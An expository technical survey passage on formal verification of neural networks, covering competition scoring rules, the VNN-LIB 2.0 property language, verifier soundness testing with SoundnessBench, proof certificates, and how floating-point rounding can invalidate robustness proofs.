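Computers round numbers, so a verifier and the program that checks its counterexample may compute slightly different outputs. Earlier editions of the competition allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance. But a tolerance changes the problem, so two tools can give contradictory answers that are both correct under the rules. For example, 1.00001 − x is positive for every x from 0 to 1, because its smallest value is 0.00001, and one tool can prove this. If the rules allow an error of 0.0001 in the input, another tool can submit the counterexample x = 1.00005, where the value is −0.00004.

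In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the stated set, which excludes x = 1.00005. They then ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of the same software. If the output broke the property exactly, the tool that submitted the input earned 10 points, and its counterexample refuted any tool that had answered "holds". If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, as at x = 1 in the example, the tool still earned 10 points, but its counterexample did not refute tools that had answered "holds".

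Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a tool with a correct proof can no longer lose 150 points because of another tool's near miss. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds its numbers, so different software could classify a borderline case differently.

### A stricter language for properties

Some disagreements between tools had a simpler cause: the tools did not read the properties in the same way. The competition supplies each network as a file in a format called ONNX and each property in a language called VNN-LIB. In Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the developers of the new version describe four faults in the old one:

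- It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants.
- It allowed only one network with one input and one output. A property such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output" needs two runs of the same network, so proposers had to merge two copies into one file. Verifiers then could not share bounds between the copies, and the file they verified was not the one in use.
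- It had no number types. A user could not specify whether a property concerned exact real numbers or the rounded numbers that computers use.
- It had no formal definition of what a property means, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly.

Version 2.0 adds a grammar, number types, a mathematical meaning for each statement, and support for several networks at once. An engineer could use it to state that a retrained network's outputs stay close to the previous network's on a given set of inputs. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent.

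One gap remains because the meaning of a property depends on what the network computes, and ONNX does not formally define that. Roy and colleagues cannot close this gap themselves, so they list what any network format must define and leave the definitions to be filled in for each version of ONNX. A working group has been preparing a formal definition for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

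All 24 regular benchmarks came with a version in the new language in 2026. The tools could read most of that language and used the old one for anything they couldn't read.

### The size of the verified networks

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). Its benchmark has 18 local robustness properties, which allow between one and all 150,528 of the input values to change slightly. The winner proved all 18 within time limits that averaged 20 minutes per property. The table compares this benchmark with six others.

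| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| cGAN (image generator) | up to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TLLVerifyBench (artificial networks) | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys (database and video control) | up to 37 million | up to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifier) | up to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
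| ViT (vision transformer) | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Several of the largest networks have only a few input values that vary, while the vision transformers are among the hardest although they are more than a thousand times smaller than VGGNet16. Their proposers had already simplified them by using two or three layers and an easier form of normalisation. The property is also modest, requiring only that the classification stay the same when each colour value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The two transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

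Language models are much larger than the networks in the competition. *StructZO* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses open models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The smaller model is 58 times the size of VGGNet16 and about 100,000 times the size of the vision transformers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) concludes that formal methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

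Memory is one obstacle. At four bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes, more than the largest graphics card in the competition holds, and the verifier must also store its bounds. Standard bound propagation keeps all of this on a single card (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts two techniques from training large models to divide α,β-CROWN's work among several cards.

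### Attempts on transformers

The architecture of language models is a second obstacle. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or an image. Its attention layers compare tokens by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. The softmax function turns the results into weights, which the layer uses to average the tokens. Such products are harder to bound than ReLUs. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but interval bounds treat the two factors as unrelated and give −1 to 1.

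Several recent methods tighten the bounds for one of these steps. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two kinds of adjustable linear bounds for the products. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) focuses on softmax, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) refines bounds using ReLUs.

Other researchers replace intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Ge, where c is a fixed centre, G is a fixed matrix, and each entry of e ranges from −1 to 1. Quantities that depend on the same entry of e stay linked. In the toy network with two equal units a and b, the output a − b + 1 and an input between 0 and 2, we can write the input as 1 + e. Both units then equal 1 + e, so the output is exactly 1, whereas intervals gave −1 to 3. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*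 (2026) applies zonotopes to language models with the tool CORA, and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by three members of the NeuralSAT group that Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards a similar representation for large GPT models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to GPT-2, a language model similar in size to VGGNet16, with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method certifies that the model's preferred next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. With a safety multiplier of 2, it certified 40% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. A multiplier of 1.5 raised the rate to 54%, but tests found false certificates, which disappeared at the higher setting. The researchers found no errors in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a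 smaller model. However, because the multiplier was chosen this way, only testing supports the method's soundness, whereas bound propagation is proven sound.

Verifiers for models that read sequences usually process the whole input step by step, so longer inputs take more computation. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) look for models in which interval bounds stay useful however long the text is. They study networks that read one token at a time and store what they have read in a state of fixed size, such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

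In the simplest case, the model multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step and adds a number that is uncertain by ±0.1. The uncertainty in the state never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, even after a million tokens. Intervals fail if the state also rotates, because a rotated box needs a larger upright box to contain it. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, the true state shrinks by about 15% per step without new input, while the box around it grows by 20%. For models without rotation, they derive certificates that cover any number of repetitions of a passage, with different small changes in each copy. On one task, they trained small models that kept most of these certificates and were over 80% accurate. The same training worked less well with Mamba itself, and accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

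## Soundness of the tools, tested with hidden counterexamples

In the 2023 neural network verification competition, the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported proofs of all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, proved 79. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists both results but adds in a footnote that Marabou's were unsound. Many of the 200 properties may be true, but Marabou had not proved them. The error came from how Marabou used Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems.

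A theorem that an algorithm is sound applies to the algorithm as described on paper, not to the program that implements it, which may be 20,000 lines long and depend on other programs such as Gurobi.

### Why the error was hard to see

As in 2026, the organisers had no list of correct answers, so only a counterexample could show that a tool's answer of "holds" was wrong. Tools usually look for counterexamples with an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in the input set C and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces h(x), returning to C whenever it steps outside. After a fixed number of steps, it restarts from another random point.

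No tool found a counterexample in the transformer benchmark, so a much better verifier and a broken one could produce exactly the same results.

ACT's 200 proofs on this benchmark in 2026 raise the same question, but ACT has a safeguard. According to Ladner and colleagues, it runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but the check can miss errors that affect only other inputs.

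### Planting a counterexample

A direct test of soundness requires properties that are known to be false but that attacks cannot refute. Zhou and colleagues created such properties for SoundnessBench by training networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen point and the right answer everywhere around it.

Each example in the benchmark is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels chosen at random. The property to verify is local robustness around the example, with ε equal to 0.2 or 0.5. Each network has 20 examples, 10 of which have a counterexample planted nearby. The other 10 are regular instances, included so that a developer cannot assume every property in the benchmark is false.

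To plant a counterexample, the researchers moved every number in the example up or down by 98% to 100% of ε, which puts the result close to a corner of the permitted region. The region has about 34 million corners with 25 inputs and about 4 × 10^22 with 75.

The training then minimises the sum of two losses. The first makes the network wrong at the planted points. For each one, it is

max(0, score of the right label − score of the wrong label + 0.01)

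If the right label scores 3.20 and the wrong one 3.01, the loss is 0.20. It falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, and increasing the lead further does not change it. Training with a standard loss would keep increasing the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead makes the planted point easier for attacks to find.

The second loss trains the network to give the correct answer everywhere else. It uses adversarial training, in which an attack searches around each example for the input that the network handles worst, and the network is trained on that input with the correct label. The two losses conflict because the planted point lies inside the region where the network is supposed to be robust. When the researchers trained only on the latest attack, the network repeatedly lost its robustness to earlier ones, so they kept the attack inputs from the last 300 passes through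 the data and trained on all of them.

Both changes to the standard method were necessary. In four test settings, training without the stored attack inputs produced no hidden counterexamples. Training with them but without the 0.01 margin produced an average of at most 1.2 per 10 attempts, and training with both produced an average of between 5.8 and 10.

After training, Zhou and colleagues searched for the planted points using projected gradient descent, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. They discarded every instance on which an attack succeeded. This left 206 of the 260 counterexamples they had planted across 26 networks of nine designs. The designs include fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across an image) and vision transformers. One network lost all 10 of its planted points,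 but 22 networks kept at least seven.

The remaining points are hard to find because the network is wrong only in a very thin region around them. For two of the networks, the researchers measured the distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input. On average, changing each input value by at most 0.0003 in one network and 0.0007 in the other was enough to reach a correctly classified input, although the permitted changes were 0.5 and 0.2.

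### Which verifiers failed

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting on the states of ReLUs and other units and once splitting the input ranges. Three of the four verifiers "proved" false properties, on the networks shown in the table. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for splitting on units and the second for splitting on inputs.

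| Network | False properties | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh units, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA, which contained an error in its treatment of average pooling. An average-pooling layer slides a small window over an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width, so that successive windows neither overlap nor leave gaps. When a network broke this assumption, the library computed incorrect bounds without a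 warning. Its developers used the SoundnessBench test cases to fix the error, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

The shared library also makes it less reliable to check results by comparing tools, as the competition does. An error in auto_LiRPA could cause both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to report wrongly that a property holds, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools.

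Marabou's developers have not found the specific cause of its failure, but they suspect the connection to the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic problems. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh networks, and it does not support vision transformers.

SoundnessBench also reproduced what happened in 2023. On the regular instances for the vision transformers, Marabou 2023 reported that all the properties held, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. On those instances alone, Marabou would have looked like the best tool by far. The instances with planted counterexamples showed that it reported false properties as holding almost as often.

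### What a pass is worth

PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave no false proofs, but a verifier can also pass by failing to finish. On the average-pooling networks, PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved none of the regular instances. On the tanh networks, only Marabou 2023 proved any. So in every design where one tool gave a false proof, the tools that passed had proved nothing, and their lack of false proofs there is almost no evidence of soundness.

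The evidence is better for fully connected networks and ordinary convolutional networks with ReLUs. No tool gave a false proof on any of these 16 networks, and the leading tools proved a fair share of the regular instances. For example, α,β-CROWN with ReLU splitting proved 55% of the regular instances on the fully connected networks with fewer layers.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to find out how large an error must be before the benchmark detects it. They ran the broken tools on four convolutional networks. In one experiment, they narrowed the input region and the computed bounds by a fixed percentage. The first false proof appeared only at 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. In another, they made the verifier discard some of the new cases in each round of branch and bound without examining them, and the first false proof appeared at 38% to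 45%. A verifier that discarded a third of the new cases in each round would therefore have passed on these four networks, although its proofs could not be trusted.

This is probably because the instances are so difficult. Narrowing the input region by a little over 2% is enough to exclude the planted point, but the broken verifier must still complete a proof for the rest of the region within 100 seconds. It can do so only if the error also makes the problem much easier, so the test is most likely to catch errors that make a tool appear unusually powerful, as happened with Marabou in 2023.

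The benchmark is also limited by its small networks and random data, and future attacks may find counterexamples that are hidden today. In a few cases, the verifiers found a counterexample that the attacks had missed. Zhou and colleagues compare their approach to fuzzing, in which programmers feed a program many artificial inputs to make it fail. Like fuzzing, SoundnessBench can show that a tool has an error but cannot show that it has none.

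### Certificates that a small program can check

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, consider it impractical in most cases to prove a verifier correct, because verifiers are complex programs written for speed. Each answer can instead be checked separately. The answer "violated" already comes with a counterexample as evidence. To support the answer "holds", a verifier can output a proof certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. If this checker rejects every faulty certificate, an error in the verifier cannot cause a wrong "holds" to be accepted.

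The certificates for ReLU networks rely on a result about linear inequalities called the Farkas lemma. Suppose that a counterexample would require two numbers x and y that satisfy both

x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + 6y ≥ 15

To prove that no such numbers exist, we can rewrite the inequalities as 4 − x − 2y ≥ 0 and 3x + 6y − 15 ≥ 0. Multiplying the first by 3 and adding the second cancels the terms in x and y, which leaves −3 ≥ 0. Since this is false, the two inequalities cannot both hold. The certificate consists of the multipliers 3 and 1. Finding suitable multipliers may take a long search when there are thousands of inequalities, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

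The multipliers of inequalities must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Multipliers of equations can have either sign. The Farkas lemma states that a set of linear equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when some multipliers produce a contradiction of this kind. One half of the lemma guarantees that every unsolvable set has such a certificate. The checker needs only the other half, that a set with a certificate has no solution. This is easy to prove, because at a solution every equation would contribute 0 to the sum and every inequality at least 0, so the sum could not be negative.

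A network with ReLUs is not linear, but a verifier can split the problem into enough cases that the network is linear in each one. In the earlier example, the network is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), x is between −1 and 1, and the property is that y is at most 1.5. A counterexample would need y − 1.5 ≥ 0.

- If x is at least 0, then y = x. A counterexample needs 1 − x ≥ 0 and x − 1.5 ≥ 0, and adding these gives −0.5 ≥ 0.
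- If x is at most 0, then y = −x. A counterexample needs 1 + x ≥ 0 and −x − 1.5 ≥ 0, and adding these again gives −0.5 ≥ 0.

The full certificate is a tree that records the split at x = 0 and the multipliers 1 and 1 for each of the two cases. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the multipliers produce a contradiction in each.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Marabou obtains the multipliers from the simplex method as it runs. If it wrongly concludes that a case is impossible, for example because of rounding, the check for that case fails and the user gets a warning. The certificates can be very long, since they need multipliers for every case. A method that always produced short ones would settle a major open question by proving that NP equals coNP, which may well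 be false.

### A checker with its own proof

The first checker for these certificates was part of Marabou. It was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic, so it could make mistakes. In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker they proved correct, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the proof applies to the same program that runs. Imandra also computes with exact numbers.

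They proved that if the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints describing a counterexample have no solution. The proof follows the structure of the tree. For a case with no further splits, it uses the easy half of the Farkas lemma. For a split, it shows that any solution of the original problem also solves at least one of the two cases, so if the checker has correctly ruled out both, the original problem has no solution either.

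Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on certificates from two sets of problems, one involving a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and the other involving robot controllers with 32 ReLUs. They left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more. Both checkers accepted all 456 remaining certificates.

| Average time per problem | Vehicle collisions (276 problems) | Robot navigation (180 problems) |
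|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 seconds | 5.62 seconds |
| C++ checker | 0.003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 seconds | 26.72 seconds |

The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long to check the proof as Marabou took to find it. It was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. They expect better data structures to make the checker considerably faster.

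For the test, they also had to switch off one of Marabou's most useful techniques, which can often use a bound on a ReLU's input to derive one on its output, or the reverse. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the example that if the input of a ReLU is at most 0, its output is also at most 0. Such steps do not follow from the Farkas lemma, because they depend on how a ReLU works. The Imandra checker can process them, but Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved that part of the checker correct. Without these steps, Marabou cannot handle larger networks well.

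Marabou also produces no certificates for units whose output is curved, such as tanh, because it can only approximate them. This method therefore does not cover the tanh networks and vision transformers on which Marabou 2023 gave false proofs.

### One certificate format for several verifiers

Marabou's certificates depend on its use of the simplex method, while the fastest verifiers use bound propagation on graphics processors. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer presented a proof format that suits any verifier that splits on ReLU states. They added it to α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

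Their certificates contain no multipliers, only a list of the cases that the verifier closed. In one example, the network has four ReLUs, which have 16 possible combinations of states. The verifier closes four cases:

- The fourth ReLU is inactive (8 combinations).
- The fourth is active and the second inactive (4 combinations).
- The fourth, second and first are all active (2 combinations).
- The fourth and second are active and the first is inactive (2 combinations).

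The checker first confirms that the list covers all the combinations. For each case, it then uses the network file and the property to set up the constraints for a counterexample, and runs Gurobi to see whether they have a solution. If Gurobi finds that every case is impossible, the checker accepts the certificate. The certificates are compact and readable, but the checker must repeat much of the mathematical work. It saves time by checking several cases at once and by testing larger cases first. If a larger case is impossible, it can skip the smaller ones inside it.

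The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 each for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Duong and colleagues tested it on 400 problems involving 16 networks, the largest of which has 1.7 million parameters. The verifiers proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, depending on the tool and its settings. The checker confirmed 93.7% of the certificates from one of the two main verifiers and 99.4% from the other. An unconfirmed certificate may still be correct, because the checker can run out of time.

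A certificate's size depends on how the verifier divides its work. NeuralSAT's certificates contained 95 cases on average, and α,β-CROWN's contained 230. But α,β-CROWN's cases were simpler, so a checker that handles many in parallel can make up some of the extra time. On 54 problems that Marabou had proved, the new checker took at most 38 seconds per problem, while Marabou's own C++ checker took up to 785.

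### What one must still trust

Both checkers replace trust in a large program with trust in a smaller set of components, but the sets differ. The checker by Duong and colleagues requires trust in Gurobi, the solver whose use led to Marabou's false results in 2023. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* includes a correctness argument that assumes the solver is right, and suggests using several solvers as a precaution. The argument covers the algorithm, not the Python code. The researchers examined the code with CrossHair, which explores possible paths through a program, but only up to a limited depth.

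The Imandra checker removes the need to trust Gurobi or rounded arithmetic, but one must still trust Imandra and the step that turns the network file and the property into constraints. The theorem starts from those constraints, so it doesn't rule out a mistake in how Marabou produced them. If that step misread an average-pooling layer, as auto_LiRPA did, Marabou could produce a valid certificate for a different network than the one in the file. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof to cover this translation. The constraints also describe a network that computes with exact numbers, while the network in use rounds them.

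## Soundness once a network runs on real hardware

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, examined whether proofs about idealised networks still hold for the networks people run, which round their numbers after almost every operation. They found a false proof from each of the eight leading verifiers they tested. The proofs were false because the verifiers had analysed a different mathematical object from the network that runs, not because of programming errors of the kind that SoundnessBench detects.

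### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets their scale. Single precision, the usual choice for neural networks, uses 32 bits and keeps 24 significant binary digits, while double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53.

Because the number of digits is fixed, there are gaps between large numbers. Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15), but the next number it can represent is 2^53 + 2. If a program adds 1 to 2^53, the result falls into the gap and the computer rounds it back to 2^53. Working from left to right therefore gives

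2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0

2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

although both sums are exactly 1. The precision matters too: 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, and the network's formula does not specify the order. In practice the order depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once). *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists several reasons why the same network can give different results. Processors split long sums into parts and compute them in parallel. Libraries choose among several algorithms for a convolution, depending on the workload, and may merge neighbouring layers to save time. The ONNX file that a verifier reads does not record any of these details.

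### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can produce in the environment where it runs. If the order of addition varies from run to run, one input can have several outputs, and the verified property must hold for all of them.

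Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This makes them theoretically sound, but the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 shows why it isn't enough:

- The verifier first computes 1 + 1 = 2 and then 2 + 2^53. Double precision can represent both results, so nothing needs rounding, and the verifier's interval is the single number 2^53 + 2.
- The network first computes 2^53 + 1, which rounds to 2^53. Adding the second 1 has the same result, so the output is 2^53, which lies outside the interval.

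If the next step subtracts 2^53, the verifier computes 2 as the only possible result, but the network computes 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds can fail in this way under every standard rounding rule. More advanced methods have the same problem. On a plain sum of fixed numbers, linear bounds reduce to interval bounds, and zonotopes reduce to slightly wider intervals that fail on a similar example.

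Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help either, since the exact sum is also 2^53 + 2. The competition's tolerance for near-miss counterexamples does not help, because the organisers run every network with one fixed version of the software.

Interval bounds cover the network's output if the verifier adds in the same order as the network. When the order is unknown, a verifier could search for the order that gives the lowest output and compute its lower bound in that order. But simple rules such as "largest number first" do not always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard.

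### Accuracy of 98.11% or 0.11%

Szász and colleagues started with a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. They made five altered versions, each designed to classify normally in some environments and wrongly in others. Two respond to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of addition.

Of the two networks whose accuracy depends on numerical precision, one classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single, and the other did the reverse. The researchers tested the other three on one computer, using two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), with and without the graphics card, and with batches of one or ten images. The table shows the accuracy of the version that failed most often.

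| Environment | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, main processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, main processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The second version failed in one of the eight environments and the third in none.

The researchers then ran the eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on 100 test images. Since each altered network can misclassify almost every image in some environment, a practically sound verifier should certify none of the images.

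All ten set-ups failed on precision. MIPVerify, for example, works in double precision and certified 97 of the 100 images for the network that fails in single precision. On the three networks whose output depends on the order of addition, the results varied with how many orders cause a failure. All ten set-ups correctly certified nothing for the first network, although two did so only because their own software happened to trigger the wrong behaviour. Four set-ups passed on the second network, and none passed on the third.

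The result for the third network is open to challenge because nobody observed that network failing. Szász and colleagues count it against the verifiers because some orders of addition make it fail, and listing every order that a complex system might use is very hard. The precision result does not depend on this argument, because nine of the ten set-ups verified in double precision, while deployed networks usually run in single precision.

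These networks are artificial, and the researchers say the alterations would be easy to spot on inspection. The experiment proves that a verifier's approval guarantees nothing about a network from an untrusted supplier. It does not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

### Networks that nobody has altered

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used adversarial training to make two small image classifiers robust, and verified them with MIPVerify. They took 32 images for each classifier and adjusted the brightness of each until the verifier only just certified it. They then searched the permitted region for an image that the network misclassified when run with each of five PyTorch implementations of convolution, and found one in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the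 other methods but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The change in brightness matters because rounding errors are tiny and can change the result only in borderline cases. Jia and Rinard also tried an incomplete verifier, CROWN, on the images of handwritten digits, which certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the adjusted ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify borderline cases, so its incompleteness gave it some accidental protection against rounding errors.

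In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether such looseness gives enough protection, using an incomplete certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and that its developers had formally verified. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes of at most about two millionths (in straight-line distance between two images). A search around the test images found none at the sizes of change that researchers normally study. At half precision (16 bits), false certificates appeared for changes of 0.0004 to 0.009.

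Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to enlarge its rounding errors. The classifier still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. Altering a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in the same way produced 370 false certificates.

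Rounding seems to be a small risk for an honestly trained network in single precision when input changes are of normal size. But a user cannot tell from a proof about exact numbers whether a particular network is of this kind. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying the network for changes of 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because without a bound on the rounding errors, nobody knows whether that margin is large enough.

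### Fixing the environment

One solution is to specify the processor, precision, rounding rule and order of every addition, and have the verifier follow that specification exactly. Szász and colleagues expect any practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions of this kind.

This reduces both speed and generality. Parallel processing makes networks fast, but it is also a main reason the order of additions varies. The verifier must add in the network's order, even if another order would suit its own hardware better. Szász and colleagues do not build such a verifier, so they give no figure for the slowdown. A proof from such a verifier covers only one configuration, and some software makes it difficult to fix even one. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, PyTorch lets users fix its choice of algorithm, but the standard program for running ONNX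 files does not.

### Certificates that include rounding error

Murray's alternative is to bound the rounding error and subtract it from the network's safety margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. If the margin at an input x is 0.50, L is 1.2 and the input may move by at most ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.36, so it stays above zero and the rival class cannot outscore the predicted one.

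A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and makes two allowances. The computed margin at x may be too high by up to E₁, and at a nearby input rounding may lower the margin by up to E₂. The certificate requires

computed margin at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

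In the example, 0.14 remains after subtracting Lε. Subtracting allowances of 0.04 and 0.05 would leave 0.05, which is enough for a certificate. Two allowances of 0.08 would total 0.16, which is more than the 0.14 available, so there would be no certificate.

The certifier calculates the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by a limited factor, and it adds its own rounding errors. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero. In single precision u is 2^−24, so for 1,000 products the factor is about 0.00006. In half precision u is 2^−11 and the factor is about 0.63, which is far too large to be useful.

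This bound holds for every order of addition, so the user does not need to know which order is used. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the machine-checked version assumes one particular order. The certifier is a separate Python program and has no such proof.

The extra allowances reduce the number of certificates. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for six classifiers. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten the allowances.

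| Classifier | Assuming exact arithmetic | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

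Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the inputs, which are large relative to the permitted change. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, so they use up more of the margin. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the 62-class EMNIST classifier has the same hidden layers and lost little.

After a calculation that takes at most a few minutes per network, the standard check takes only 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and the version with measurements takes up to 16. An older tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding, but its single-precision mode verified at most 0.02% of the images for four of five classifiers.

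The main drawback is a loss of generality. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certified nothing in half precision. The theory does not cover merged operations or routines written for specific hardware. Jia and Rinard had already warned that faster convolution algorithms such as Winograd can invalidate this type of rounding analysis because these algorithms do not compute the sums in the standard way.

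### Verifying the program

Another approach is to verify the code that runs rather than an idealised network. In exact arithmetic, for example, the function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never gives a smaller output for a larger input. In single precision, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would therefore prove a property that the program violates.

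Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested how well general-purpose software verifiers handle such code. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property to be checked holds for 450 programs and fails for 462. For functions with one input, they could find the right answer by trying every 32-bit floating-point number. They designed many of the other programs to have a known answer.

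Eight verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The errors were all false alarms except for ten cases in which PeSCo declared a faulty program safe.

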